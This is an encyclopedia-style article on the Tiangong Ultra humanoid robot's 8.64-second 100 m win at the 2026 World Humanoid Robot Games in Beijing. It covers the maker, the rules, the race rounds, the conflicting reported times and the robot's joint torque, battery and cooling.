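# Tiangong Ultra's 8.64-second 100 metres at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games

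## The robot, its maker and earlier robot sprints

Tiangong Ultra is a humanoid robot made by the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, a company also known as X-Humanoid. On 26 August 2026, one won the 100 m final for larger robots at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. It finished in 8.64 seconds, 0.94 seconds faster than the human world record of 9.58 that Usain Bolt set in 2009. It then crashed into a padded barrier beyond the finish line, as did several rivals, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026).

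A humanoid robot has a roughly human layout, which for running means two legs, a trunk and usually arms. The rulebook for the first Games in 2025, 世界人形机器人运动会组委会's *2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则* (2025), required a runner to have a trunk, upper limbs and two feet. The distance from its centre of gravity to its soles, at full stretch, had to be between 40% and 70% of its height.

Engineers count a robot's degrees of freedom, the independent ways it can move. Each is usually one powered joint axis, so a simple knee has one and a hip that swings forwards, swings sideways and twists has three. A joint module drives each axis and contains a motor, a gearbox, sensors and electronics in a single unit. It produces torque, or turning force, measured in newton metres (N·m). Holding a one-kilogram weight at the end of a level, one-metre bar takes about 10 N·m at the pivot. Sprinting requires high torque at high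 speed, because each leg must push hard against the ground for an instant and then swing forward in time for its next step.

Software sets the torque at every joint many times a second. Developers often train this software by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A program controls a robot, usually a simulated one at first, and receives a reward for good results such as covering ground without falling. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the behaviour that earned rewards.

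### X-Humanoid and the Tiangong robots

X-Humanoid registered in November 2023 in the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, also called Yizhuang or E-Town. According to Xinhua's *Beijing Establishes Humanoid Robot Innovation Center* (2023), it was created jointly by companies that make complete robots, components and large AI models. It was meant to build hardware and software platforms and work on industry-wide problems, such as developing an open-source operating system. From the start it was something between an ordinary company and a public research institute.

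The Shenzhen robot maker UBTech, the Beijing machinery group Jingcheng and the robotics arm of the phone maker Xiaomi each held 28.57% of X-Humanoid in April 2025, and a Yizhuang robotics company held the remaining 14.29%, according to the company-registry data in Wenxuecity's *“天工Ultra”夺得机器人马拉松冠军* (2025). Those percentages have been out of date since February 2026, when X-Humanoid took its first outside money, more than 700 million yuan (about $100 million), from state-backed funds, the internet company Baidu and others, as reported in Caixin's *Beijing Humanoid Robotics Hub Raises $100 Million in First Funding Round* (2026).

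UBTech has a larger role in the centre than its share alone would give it. *百米新纪录8.64秒！中国人形机器人再创新纪录* (张, 2026) called UBTech a large shareholder of the centre and its "general-manager unit", meaning the shareholder responsible for its management. Xiong Youjun's positions at both organisations are stronger evidence, since UBTech supplied the article's pictures and video and the description could be read as self-promotion. Xinhua's *UBTECH-backed robot triumphs in historic half-marathon* (2025) quoted Xiong as the centre's chief executive, and UBTECH's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists him as an executive director, deputy general manager and chief technology officer of UBTech.

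The city of Beijing also has a stake in the robot's success. A deputy head of its Bureau of Economy and Information Technology spoke for the new centre in 2023, and the bureau's director presented the 2026 Games to the press. Much of the public information about the robot therefore comes from bodies with such a stake, though this does not cast doubt on the recorded time.

Tiangong, spelled "Tien Kung" in some English texts, is a family of robots. The general-purpose line has reached version 3.0. An X-Humanoid brochure (2025) lists the previous version, Tiangong 2.0, as 173 cm tall and 73 kg, with 42 degrees of freedom, hands, tactile sensors and three depth cameras. Ultra is the family's running model. In April 2025 it was about 180 cm tall and weighed 52 kg by Xinhua's figure, some 20 kg less than the 2.0. A third model, Omni, competes among the smaller robots and won their 400 m at the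 2026 Games in 45.66 seconds, according to the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026).

These are names of models, not individual machines. Several teams entered Tiangong Ultras in 2026, and the one that ran 8.64 seconds belonged to Tianjiao Team, which 张 described as a joint effort of Peking University and X-Humanoid. Tiangong robots are also listed for sale on the shopping site JD.com, at prices Caixin reported as 299,000 to 779,000 yuan.

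### Robot running up to the summer of 2025

Cassie, a two-legged robot with no arms or head, used to hold the 100 m record for bipedal robots. Made by the American company Agility Robotics and controlled by a laboratory at Oregon State University, it ran the distance in 24.73 seconds on 11 May 2022. Guinness World Records' *Fastest 100 m by a bipedal robot* attributes the result to training in simulation, a common way to speed up reinforcement learning, which gave Cassie's controller about a year of training in one week. The laboratory had reached much higher speeds in simulation. The real robot was slower on the track because the simulated Cassie was an imperfect copy, a problem that roboticists call the sim-to-real gap.

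Guinness required the robot to start the record run from a standing pose and return to one after the line. The entry reads, "It cannot simply run 100 metres and crash." Meeting this condition was the hard part, because the network that could run could not stand still. The team trained a second network for standing and had to work out exactly when to switch between the two. Tiangong Ultra's 8.64-second run would not have met the condition, because it ended against a barrier.

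Tiangong Ultra first became widely known when it won the first half-marathon for humanoid robots, held in Yizhuang on 19 April 2025. It finished in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, an average of 7.9 km/h over the 21.1 km. Xinhua reported a pace of 10 km/h and a top speed of about 12 km/h, so the robot must have spent a good part of the race stopped or moving slowly. Human helpers accompanied the robots, and the rules allowed teams to change batteries and swap robots. Only six teams finished. According to Wenxuecity, a spokesman for the winners said they had needed to make the body lighter and steadier and to deal with joints that heated up over a long run.

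### The 2025 final and its 21.50 seconds

The first World Humanoid Robot Games followed in August 2025. Yu (2025), in *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing*, described the 100 m final of 17 August. Ninety robots had entered, and two rounds had cut the field to two Tiangong Ultras and two H1 robots from the Chinese company Unitree. The H1s ran under remote control and finished in 22.08 and 24.53 seconds. A Tiangong Ultra won gold with 21.50, a figure that people still misread.

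The two models competed under different terms. Under the organising committee's rulebook, officials multiplied a remote-controlled robot's time by 1 and a fully autonomous robot's time by 0.8. An autonomous robot could therefore take almost 25% longer than a remote-controlled one and still win. Its operators could send it the command to start but could not control it after that. An X-Humanoid official said in Huanqiu's *人形机器人,更快更高更强* that a remote-controlled robot relies on a human brain to see its surroundings, plan its path and help it balance. The Tiangong Ultras used their own cameras and lane-keeping methods from research on self-driving cars.

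The 21.50 seconds is the adjusted time. Huanqiu reported that an H1 crossed the line first, but even the faster H1 took 22.08 seconds, so Tiangong Ultra's raw time must have been longer than 21.50. Under the rule, it was 21.50 ÷ 0.8, or about 26.9 seconds. heise online's *Unitree's humanoid H1 robot reaches 10.1 m/s in the 100m sprint* gives the raw time as 26.87 seconds. Tiangong Ultra had to finish within 27.60 seconds to beat the faster H1, so it won with about 0.7 seconds to spare.

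The usual comparison understates Tiangong Ultra's improvement. The Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* compared the 2026 times with "last year's time, which was 21.5 seconds". On that basis, the winning time fell by a factor of about 2.5 in a year. Tiangong Ultra's time on the clock fell from 26.87 seconds to 8.64, a factor of 3.1.

For humanoid robots in general, the fairer starting point is the H1's 22.08 seconds, or the nearly 20 seconds that Yu gave for the H1s in the semifinals. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026) put the best time of the 2025 Games at "over 12 seconds", which matches none of these results and is probably a mistake.

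### From 10 metres per second to the 2026 Games

By early 2026 companies were advertising top speeds close to a champion sprinter's average. On 2 February the Chinese firm MirrorMe unveiled Bolt, a 175 cm, 75 kg humanoid, and claimed a top speed of 10 metres per second. Index.vn (2026) reported that claim and a forecast by Unitree's chief executive, Wang Xingxing, that a humanoid would run 100 m in under 10 seconds by mid-year. In April Unitree released a video of an H1 reaching 10.1 m/s.

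Those were peak speeds, which are much easier to reach than the same average. Running 100 m in 10 seconds requires an average of 10 m/s including the standing start, so the robot has to run well above 10 m/s later in the race. Unitree gave no time for its 100 m and said its speed measurement might contain an error. The H1 also strayed from its line, and heise online thought it would probably have been disqualified in an official race.

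The half-marathon of 19 April 2026 was a firmer result because it came with a finishing time. Lightning, a robot from the Chinese device maker Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record of 57:20. The organisers again favoured autonomy, this time by multiplying remote-controlled times by 1.2, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026). Lightning steered itself, so its 50:26 is an unadjusted time, unlike the 21.50 of the previous summer. A remote-controlled Honor robot had finished earlier, in 48:19, but the multiplier raised its time to roughly 58 minutes. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) reported that Lightning hit a barricade and fell in the last stretch, and people helped it up.

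Four months later, Chinese media reported that the same model, Lightning, had run a practice 100 m in 9.32 seconds. *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record* (Majumdar, 2026) repeated the report on 22 August, the day the 2026 Games opened. Wang's forecast had been off by weeks at most. The average speeds below are each distance divided by the clock time.

| Date | Robot | Run | Clock time | Average speed |
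|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Cassie | 100 m | 24.73 s | 4.0 m/s |
| April 2025 | Tiangong Ultra | Half-marathon | 2:40:42 | 2.2 m/s |
| August 2025 | Unitree H1 | 100 m | 22.08 s | 4.5 m/s |
| August 2025 | Tiangong Ultra | 100 m | 26.87 s | 3.7 m/s |
| April 2026 | Lightning | Half-marathon | 50:26 | 7.0 m/s |
| August 2026 | Lightning | 100 m (practice) | 9.32 s | 10.7 m/s |
| August 2026 | Tiangong Ultra | 100 m | 8.64 s | 11.6 m/s |

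In April 2026, Lightning averaged a higher speed over 21 km than any robot in the 2025 final had over 100 m.

The second Games ran from 22 to 26 August 2026 in the National Speed Skating Oval, a 2022 Winter Olympics venue known in Beijing as the Ice Ribbon. The Beijing government had hosted the first Games with the broadcaster China Media Group, the World Robot Cooperation Organization and RoboCup Asia-Pacific, according to China Daily. The second Games had 666 teams and 2,056 robots, up from 280 teams the year before, according to the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). The number of events rose from 26 to 51. Thirty were contests such as running, football and weightlifting, and the other 21 were practical tasks in settings such as hotels and emergency response.

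The entrants came from 16 countries, but the field was overwhelmingly Chinese. Going by the figures in Newsgd's *Robot participation quadruples at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026), only 25 teams, with 81 robots, came from abroad. The organisers tightened the rules on autonomy, sorted the sprinters by size, and scheduled the 100 m final for the larger robots at the end of the programme.

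## The race: rules, rounds and winning time

The 100 m took place indoors at the National Speed Skating Oval, with separate divisions for large and small robots. Every sprinter had to be fully autonomous, a requirement the Beijing Municipal Government (2026) announced in April. A year earlier, teams could use remote control.

The rule's wording has caused some confusion because the Beijing government's English summary exempts "the 100m and 400m hurdle races" from full autonomy, which could be read as including the flat 100 m. The Chinese version in 央视新闻's *第二届世界人形机器人运动会将举行51个项目1301场比赛* (2026), from the news service of the state broadcaster CCTV, exempts only the 100 m and 400 m obstacle races.

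The winning time of 8.64 seconds is very probably the robot's actual running time. In 2025 officials multiplied autonomous robots' times by 0.8. If they had done so again, the robot would have actually taken 10.8 seconds, which is slower than Bolt. But every robot in this race was autonomous, so a multiplier would have had no purpose, and 央视新闻 mentions weighting only for the practical tasks, where a remote-controlled robot's score counted half.

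The results of Lightning, the Honor robot that won the 2026 half-marathon, also suggest that heat times were not adjusted. Lightning ran 9.32 seconds in practice on 22 August and 9.47 in its heat that day. If the heat time had been adjusted, the clock time would have been 11.84 seconds, about 2.5 seconds slower than in practice.

### Time limit and check-in

The organisers cut the time limit from three minutes to one for the 100 m, from 15 minutes to five for the 400 m, and from 40 minutes to 15 for the 1,500 m. A robot can cover 100 m in a minute at 1.7 m/s, a brisk walking pace, so the new 100 m limit affected only the slowest entrants. CCTV News presented the change as part of a general tightening of the rules after the first Games, where finishing had often counted as a win.

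Referees inspected each robot before it went to the track. The newspaper Beijing News described the inspection in *机器人中短跑一年内全面超越人类* (2026), drawing on Wang Zhengran, the chief check-in referee for track and field. Robots in the running events needed rubber soles and could not wear spikes. Each entry had three number bibs, one for the robot and two for its operators, which limited the crew to two. Referees also checked the size of logos and the robot's height, and confirmed that it would run autonomously. The article does not explain how they confirmed this.

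Tiangong Ultra, which is about 180 cm tall, ran in the large-size division. Neither the Beijing government's summary nor CCTV News's gives the height that separated large robots from small ones.

### Start, lanes and finish

The 2026 announcements do not cover the start, lane violations or the finish. The best available guide is the 2025 rulebook from the Games' organising committee (世界人形机器人运动会组委会), though its details may have changed.

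Under the 2025 rules, a robot started from a standing position behind the line and could leave only after the gun. If the operator of an autonomous robot waited for the gun before sending the start command, the robot's time included the operator's reaction time. A robot that lifted a foot between "on your marks" and the gun received a yellow card and a two-second penalty. That penalty would have decided a race as close as the opening heat of 2026, which Tiangong Ultra won by 0.08 seconds.

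A robot that stepped outside its lane committed a violation, but it was penalised only if it interfered with another robot. Each interference added five seconds to its time. If a robot fell, its operators could ask a referee for permission to enter the track and stand it up, with the clock still running. Teams could not change batteries during the race.

The run ended when any part of the robot's trunk, which excluded the head, neck, arms and legs, reached the finish line. The 100 m rules set no condition on what happened next, so a robot that crashed after crossing the line had still finished. The rules did not specify the timing equipment or exactly when the clock started.

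Time penalties remained in force in 2026, but the lane plan changed. Tiangong Omni's winning time of 45.66 seconds in the small-size 400 m included a penalty, according to the Beijing News. The 2025 track had nine lanes, each 1.22 m wide, and robots raced only in lanes 2, 4, 6 and 8, with an empty lane on either side as a buffer. The large-size final of 2026 had five runners, one more than that plan allowed.

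### From the opening heat to the final

The table gives the main large-size results. A dash means that the reports name no team or give no time.

| Date | Round | Robot | Team | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August | Opening heat, 1st | Tiangong Ultra | Tianzhuo | 9.39 s |
| 22 August | Opening heat, 2nd | Lightning | — | 9.47 s |
| 22 August | Opening heat, 3rd | Unitree robot | — | 12.41 s |
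| 22 August | Later heat | Tiangong Ultra | — | 9.34 s |
| 22 August | Later heat | Tiangong Ultra | — | 9.32 s |
| 25 August | Semifinal | Lightning | — | 8.94 s |
| 25 August | Semifinal | Tiangong Ultra | — | 8.86 s |
| 26 August | Final, 1st | Tiangong Ultra | Tianjiao | 8.64 s |
| 26 August | Final, 2nd | — | Tianxiao | — |
| 26 August | Final, 3rd | — | Fenghuo Shandian | — |

The first race was part of the opening ceremony and seems to have been a proper heat. The published schedule put 100 m preliminaries on that evening, and 魏 (2026), in *9.39s超过博尔特，北京人形天工Ultra打破人类百米记录*, described the race as the first heat of the large-size division. AsiaOne's *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record at Beijing games* (2026) also called it a preliminary heat, although Global Times called it a demonstration at one point in a preview of the final.

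Tiangong Ultra fell behind Lightning early and overtook it near the finish, according to Baptista, Wang and Diviggiano of Reuters. *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100-Meter Record with Unexpected Race Conclusion* (Ramirez, 2026) puts the winning margin at a body length. That roughly matches the 0.08-second gap, since a robot moving at more than 10 m/s covers about a metre in that time.

Guo Yijie, who leads development of Tiangong Ultra at X-Humanoid, told Global Times that his robot started and accelerated more slowly than Lightning but had a higher top speed. 凤凰网科技's *荣耀机器人“闪电”百米8.94秒再破人类纪录，“元气仔”包揽小型组前四* (2026), which was based on Honor's announcement, gave Lightning's peak speed in its 9.32-second practice run as 14.5 m/s. A robot that held that speed from start to finish would need only 6.9 seconds, which shows how much time a robot can lose before it reaches full speed. The race results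 did not include a comparable peak speed for Tiangong Ultra.

More Tiangong Ultras ran after the ceremony, finishing in 9.34 and 9.32 seconds despite what the Beijing News reported were mistakes at the start. Many later accounts leave out these heats. Baptista and colleagues, for example, wrote that the semifinal lowered a mark of 9.39, when a Tiangong Ultra had already run 9.32. The heats may have been left out partly because Lightning also ran 9.32, though in practice rather than in competition.

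Reuters called the next round, on 25 August, the semifinal. Global Times called it the repechage, which normally means a second chance for competitors who lost in an earlier round, though Tiangong Ultra had not needed one. The Chinese term, 复赛, means the round after the heats.

Lightning ran first and set a Games record of 8.94 seconds, according to 快科技's *8.86秒轻松超越博尔特！人形机器人百米竞速再次刷新纪录* (2026). Tiangong Ultra then took the record with 8.86. The two models probably ran in separate races, because Global Times wrote on the day of the final that they had already met once, at the opening ceremony. Their times again differed by 0.08 seconds. Lightning had improved by 0.53 seconds since its heat, and the best Tiangong Ultra time had improved by 0.46.

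Xinhua's photo captions name five teams on the track in the final: Feileishen, Tianxiao, Tianjiao, Jinghong Power and Fenghuo Shandian. Tianjiao won in 8.64 seconds, 0.22 seconds faster than the semifinal record. *北京人形包揽机器人运动会百米决赛冠亚军* (高, 2026) lists Tianxiao second and Fenghuo Shandian third. Neither account gives times for the other teams, so the winning margin is unknown.

The accounts also leave Lightning's place unclear. Global Times had announced it for the final, and Jinghong Power had used a Lightning in the 400 m three days earlier. Fenghuo Shandian's name includes the Chinese word for lightning, also the name of Honor's robot, but this only hints at which robot the team ran. 高 described both Tianjiao and Tianxiao as X-Humanoid teams, so an Honor robot could have finished third at best.

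In the small-size division, Honor's Yuanqizai robots took the first four places in the heats, with a best time of 12.02 seconds. Two X-Humanoid teams took the top two places in the final, with Tianxiao winning in 11.98 seconds and Tianzhuo coming second. Honor Shuangchi was third.

### Conflicting times

Published times for the semifinal differ by a few hundredths of a second. Reuters, AP, Global Times and 快科技 gave 8.86 seconds. A short bulletin from 央视新闻 after the final gave 8.85, which Yicai and other outlets repeated. Some reports gave 8.83.

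The difference between 8.85 and 8.86 could come from rounding. Human athletics rounds photo-finish times up to the next hundredth, so a reading of 8.853 would become 8.86, but dropping the last digit would give 8.85. Rounding cannot explain 8.83. The most widely reported figure, 8.86, is the safest to use. All three times are faster than Lightning's 8.94 and slower than the time in the final.

AP, the Beijing government, Xinhua, Reuters and 央视新闻 all reported a winning time of 8.64 seconds in the final, so the time is not in serious doubt.

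### Which robot improved

The successive times of 9.39, 8.86 and 8.64 seconds belong to at least two teams. The Beijing government and 魏 both credited the 9.39 to Tianzhuo, while the 8.64 belonged to Tianjiao. In Reuters' report on the final, Jiang and Baptista wrote of these times that "the robot improved rapidly through the event", which makes it sound like a single machine got faster.

央视新闻's bulletin added to the confusion by naming Tianjiao as the winner and then listing the 9.39 and the semifinal time in the same sentence, as if one team had run all three times. AP was more careful, writing that "another" robot had run the 9.39 and that the three records belonged to the same model. Global Times reported that different teams had entered the Tiangong robots that ran 9.39, 9.34 and 9.32.

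The 2025 rules allowed each team one robot per event and did not let teams change robots during the competition. If the organisers kept those rules, the Tianzhuo and Tianjiao teams probably had separate robots in the 100 m.

It is less clear which machine ran the semifinal. The reports credit the 8.86 to Tiangong Ultra without naming a team. According to Baptista and colleagues, that robot hit a mat beyond the finish, collapsed and had a small fire in its torso. It would have needed repairs to run again the next day. Repairs were possible, because teams had a workshop with 24 repair stations in the car park under the venue, open from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m., according to The Beijing News.

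The drop from 9.39 to 8.64 seconds is therefore between the fastest Tiangong Ultras in each round, and some of it could reflect differences between machines or teams' settings. Those differences looked small at the start. Only 0.07 seconds separated the three times recorded on 22 August, much less than the gain of almost half a second by the semifinal. Lightning's similar gain suggests that both makers' teams made their robots faster between rounds, although neither has published what changed.

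A team's name does not identify a model either, since Tianxiao and Tianzhuo each competed in both size classes. Tianxiao won the small-size final and came second in the large-size final. Tianzhuo won the opening large-size heat and took silver in the small-size event. 高 listed Tianjiao only as an X-Humanoid team, while 张 described it as a joint effort with Peking University, which would give the university a share of the win. The two descriptions are compatible, but neither makes clear who built, trained or operated the winning robot.

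### The 400 m and 1,500 m

Tiangong Ultra also won the longer races in its division. It ran the 400 m in 39.70 seconds in the heats and 38.15 seconds in the final on 23 August, according to IT之家's *38.15秒跑完400米，天工队夺得本届人形机器人运动会首金* (2026). This was the first gold medal of the Games, and it went to another team, called Tiangong. The human record is 43.03 seconds, and a Unitree robot won the event in 2025 in 1 minute 28.03 seconds.

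The other three finalists all used Lightning robots, as Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) reported. They finished in 39.45, 39.66 and 40.08 seconds. Like Tiangong Ultra, Lightning was used by several teams, so its results need the same care.

Tianzhuo won the 1,500 m later that day in 2 minutes 21.64 seconds. The winning time in 2025 was 6 minutes 34.40 seconds, according to the Beijing government. The first six robots all beat the human record of 3 minutes 26 seconds. 凤凰网科技 gave Lightning's time as 2 minutes 30 seconds.

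| Distance | Winning time | Average speed | Speed of the human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8.64 s | 11.6 m/s | 10.4 m/s |
| 400 m | 38.15 s | 10.5 m/s | 9.3 m/s |
| 1,500 m | 2:21.64 | 10.6 m/s | 7.3 m/s |

The robots ran slightly faster on average over 1,500 m than over 400 m, which no human champion could do. One likely reason is that the slow standing start takes up a smaller part of a longer race. Bends also affect speed, and Guo told the Beijing News that his team tuned the robot for quick acceleration in the 100 m and for fast cornering in the other two events.

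### Status of the record

The 8.64 seconds is a Games record. Global Times described it as the Games' "own record", and no outside body is known to have ratified it. The organisers appointed 223 referees across all events, 100 more than in 2025, including 28 with international rank. They also strengthened the arbitration committee, according to 央视新闻. This is good reason to trust the result as an official competition time, but outsiders cannot check it to the hundredth because the organisers have not published the timing method or the raw finish data.

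In September, Open Magazine's *What's next for TianGong Ultra, the Chinese robot that outran Usain Bolt?* (2026) still listed the robot's time as 8.64 seconds. As of early December 2026, no humanoid robot is known to have run the 100 metres faster.

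## The robot's body: joints, weight, power and cooling

A running robot lands on one leg, stops its body from sinking, pushes backwards against the track, then swings the leg forward for the next landing. Tiangong Ultra took more than 50 steps in its 9.39-second heat, according to a review of the race video in AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026). It stood still for almost a second after the start signal, then took about six steps a second. Each leg therefore had about a third of a second to land, push off and come forward again.

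X-Humanoid has described the 2026 robot's hardware only in outline, with few numbers. Its engineers mention stronger and faster joints, a lighter body with the heavy parts placed higher, and a battery that can release its energy faster. Simple mechanics explains why each change would help.

### Joint torque and speed

Landing puts a heavy load on the knee. If a sprinting robot has a foot on the ground only half the time, the leg must push up with an average of twice the robot's weight during contact, or about 1,500 newtons for a 75 kg machine. If the bent knee sits 20 cm from the line of that force, its motor needs about 300 N·m to keep the leg from folding, and more when the force peaks.

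Han Gang, a motion-control specialist at X-Humanoid, said in Cover News' *百米8.86秒！机器人运动会何以跑出新极限？* (2026) that his team's 1.8 m robot used 300 N·m joint modules in 2025, and that 800 N·m joints had become common across the industry in 2026. 沈 (2026), in *8.64秒之后，广东人形机器人剑指“10万台”*, reported the same increase in Tiangong Ultra's hips, knees and ankles, but named no source.

The 800 N·m figure is probably a peak that a joint can produce only briefly, though neither article specifies this. The figure is least convincing for the ankle, because a module that strong is heavy and the end of the leg is the worst place for weight. Mounting the motor higher up and driving the ankle through a rod or belt would avoid this problem.

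More hip torque also lets the robot push harder against the ground. With a leg 0.9 m long, 300 N·m at the hip gives about 330 newtons of backward push at the sole, and 800 N·m gives about 890, which is more than the robot's weight of roughly 740 newtons. Rubber soles might slip before the hip reached its limit, so hip torque may no longer limit the robot's acceleration at the start.

Strong joints also have to turn quickly. While a foot is on the ground, the hip passes over it at running speed, so the leg has to rotate at roughly the running speed divided by the leg's length. At 5 m/s, more than Tiangong Ultra averaged in the 2025 final, a 0.9 m leg rotates at about 5.6 radians per second (a radian is about 57 degrees). At the 11.6 m/s average of the 2026 final, it rotates at about 13. Guo Yijie's interview with Baptista in September 2026 put the robot's top speed above 17 m/s, which requires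 about 19 radians per second. The knee can provide some of this rotation, but a hip that turned too slowly would slow the robot down.

Guo told the Beijing News in *开赛两天连超人类纪录！* (2026) that torque and speed had both risen considerably and that the motors were more powerful. Changing the gears alone could not have raised both, because gearing a motor down multiplies its torque and divides its speed by the same factor. If both rose, the motors must be more powerful.

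Power is torque multiplied by angular speed:

P = τ × ω

A joint turning at 10 radians per second delivers 3 kW if it produces 300 N·m of torque, and 8 kW if it produces 800 N·m. These figures are only illustrative, because a motor's available torque falls as it spins faster, and Tiangong Ultra's joints may not reach these torques at that speed. The spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the battery's, which leaves less voltage to drive current through the windings. Calculating the real peak power requires the joint's torque at each speed, which X-Humanoid has not published.

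Han thought the stronger joints had doubled running speed in a year. Tiangong Ultra's average speed over 100 m more than doubled, so the joints probably don't explain all of the increase. He also said that hardware sets the upper limit and that control software has to improve along with it.

### The comparison with an electric car

The makers say the maximum torque of these joints is high enough for a small electric car. The Beijing News credited this remark to Han on 23 August, and Cover News credited it to Guo four days later. Cover News interviewed both men, so it may have confused them, or both may have used the same company line. The earlier attribution, to Han, is slightly safer.

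The torques of a robot joint and a car can be compared fairly only if both are measured on the same side of the gearbox. An 800 N·m figure for a robot joint is almost certainly its output after gearing. With a gear ratio of 16 to 1, and ignoring friction, the motor inside would produce only 50 N·m, half of the roughly 100 N·m that a small city car's motor produces. The car's gears might turn that 100 N·m into 1,000 N·m at the wheels.

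Measured at the output, the joint and the small car produce torque in the same range, so the remark is fair about torque. The comparison does not extend to speed, since a joint turning at 20 radians per second would drive a wheel of 28 cm radius at only about 20 km/h. A car also has to keep going for hours, while a robot's joint needs its highest torque for a fraction of each stride.

### Moving weight towards the hips

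Larger motors are heavier, and a sprinter has to throw the weight of its legs back and forth several times a second. How hard that is depends on the moment of inertia, a measure of how strongly an object resists changes in its rotation. For a small mass it is the mass multiplied by the square of its distance from the joint:

I = m × r²

A 2 kg motor mounted at the knee, half a metre below the hip, has a moment of inertia about the hip of 2 × 0.5², or 0.5 kg·m². If the same motor is 10 cm from the hip, this falls to 2 × 0.1², or 0.02 kg·m², which is 25 times less. If the leg goes from swinging backwards at 10 radians per second to swinging forwards at the same speed in a tenth of a second, the hip needs 100 N·m to reverse the motor's swing when it is at the knee, and 4 N·m when it is near the hip. The motor at the knee would use a third of the torque available from a 300 N·m hip joint.

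According to 沈, the team moved motors and other components towards the hips, following a principle from biomechanics. Animals that run fast tend to have their muscle high on the leg and a light lower leg. Tang Jian, X-Humanoid's chief technology officer, gave a similar account in Phoenix TV's *天工机器人百米赛是如何跑出8.86秒的？* (2026), saying the heavier joints now sit as high as possible. A motor near the hip usually bends the knee through rods, belts or gears, but neither account describes the robot's mechanism.

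Shen said the motors were moved up the leg because the robot's taller body had a higher centre of gravity. But moving them up raises the centre of gravity further, so the lighter lower leg is the better explanation.

Baptista wrote that Tiangong Ultra's "heavier legs" limited its early acceleration, but that past about 10 m/s the robot could keep gaining speed and catch its rivals. This fits the opening heat, when Tiangong Ultra trailed Lightning before overtaking it. It also suggests that the new motors provided more power at high speed but added mass that slowed the robot's initial acceleration. Putting that mass near the hips only partly reduces this effect.

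AsiaOne reported that X-Humanoid had also redesigned parts of the torso and waist to make them lighter and to reduce the effort of moving the body during a run. The developers increased the robot's range of movement as well, which can allow a longer stride, but they have not said which joints this involved.

Engineers can cut only so much weight. Before the 2025 half-marathon, X-Humanoid's head of public relations, Wei Jiaxing, told China's state broadcaster in *轻量化设计+运动算法迭代* (2025) that the problem was balancing weight and stiffness. A heavy robot is less agile, but a body that flexes too much is less stable. The body must also be strong. Guo told Baptista that "legs broke, waists broke" during development.

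### Battery, electronics and heat

An 8.64-second race uses very little energy. If the whole robot drew 10 kW throughout, which is only a guess, it would use 24 watt-hours, less than half of what a typical laptop battery holds. The difficulty is delivering it fast enough. A 500 watt-hour pack supplying 10 kW would be empty in three minutes, and at 50 volts it would have to deliver 200 amperes. Many batteries of that capacity would overheat or lose voltage under such a load.

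Tang said the team chose a battery with a high discharge rate, one that can release a large current at once. Guo also told the Beijing News that the rising power demands of competition required more reliable control boards, which run the robot, and power boards, which distribute its electricity. A momentary drop in voltage could weaken the joints mid-stride or restart the computer that controls them.

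Han stressed that the battery also had a very large capacity. Capacity matters more in the 1,500 m, where Tianzhuo's winning run would have used about 390 watt-hours at the same assumed 10 kW, about 16 times as much as the sprint. 快科技 reports that Tiangong Ultra has a quick-change battery, which would be useful between rounds.

The robot uses some of its power to overcome air resistance. Tang said it now runs with its body lower to reduce resistance. For a machine with about the frontal area of a human runner, overcoming air resistance takes only around 30 watts at 5 m/s. The power needed rises with the cube of speed, so at 17 m/s it would be about 1.3 kW. Running lower could now save a few hundred watts, though it would have made little difference a year ago.

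A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current. Raising the output from 300 to 800 N·m with the same motor and gearbox would therefore produce about seven times as much heat. 沈 reported that the engineers had redesigned the cooling structure and made it 30% more effective. That would offset only a small part of a sevenfold increase in heat, so most of the extra torque must have come from larger or better motors, or from different gearing.

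Cooling probably made little difference to the 100 m. In a race of under nine seconds, most of the heat stays in the motor windings and the metal around them. Better cooling would help more over 1,500 m and in the repeated test runs the team made between rounds.

Heat may affect how a robot holds its arms. Han said that fast arm swings put a large load on the shoulders and can overheat them. He was talking about Tiangong Omni, which ran with its hands raised beside its face and balanced by twisting its waist and hips. Nobody at X-Humanoid has said whether overheating was also a consideration for Tiangong Ultra's arms.

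### Height and weight

Most reports of the 2026 Games gave Tiangong Ultra's weight as 52 or 55 kg, but these figures almost certainly belong to the 2025 robot. The Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025) described the race's winner as about 1.8 m tall and around 55 kg, and Xinhua gave its weight as 52 kg at the time.

IT之家's *39.70s！北京人形天工Ultra打破人类400米记录，夺得比赛第一* (August 2026) listed a height of 180 cm, a weight of 52 kg and a top speed of 12 km/h. The outlet had evidently copied these figures from an old description of the robot, since the same article reported a 400 m run in 39.70 seconds, an average of 36 km/h.

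Baptista gave the weight as 75 kg. This is the best figure available for the 2026 machine because it comes from an interview with the engineer who leads its development and is given alongside a top speed far above the 2025 robot's. Open Magazine repeated the figure from Reuters, so it is not independent confirmation.

| Published | Source | Robot | Height | Weight | Top speed given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
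| April 2025 | Beijing Municipal Government | Tiangong Ultra | 1.8 m | 55 kg | 3.3 m/s |
| February 2026 | China Daily | Bolt | 1.75 m | 75 kg | 10 m/s |
| April 2026 | China Daily | Unitree H1 | — | 62 kg | 10 m/s |
| 22 August 2026 | TVB News | Unnamed | 1.8 m | 80 kg | Over 11 m/s |
| 23 August 2026 | IT之家 | Tiangong Ultra | 1.8 m | 52 kg | 3.3 m/s |
| 26 August 2026 | 快科技 | Tiangong Ultra | 1.8 m | 55 kg | — |
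| September 2026 | Baptista | Tiangong Ultra | — | 75 kg | Over 17 m/s |

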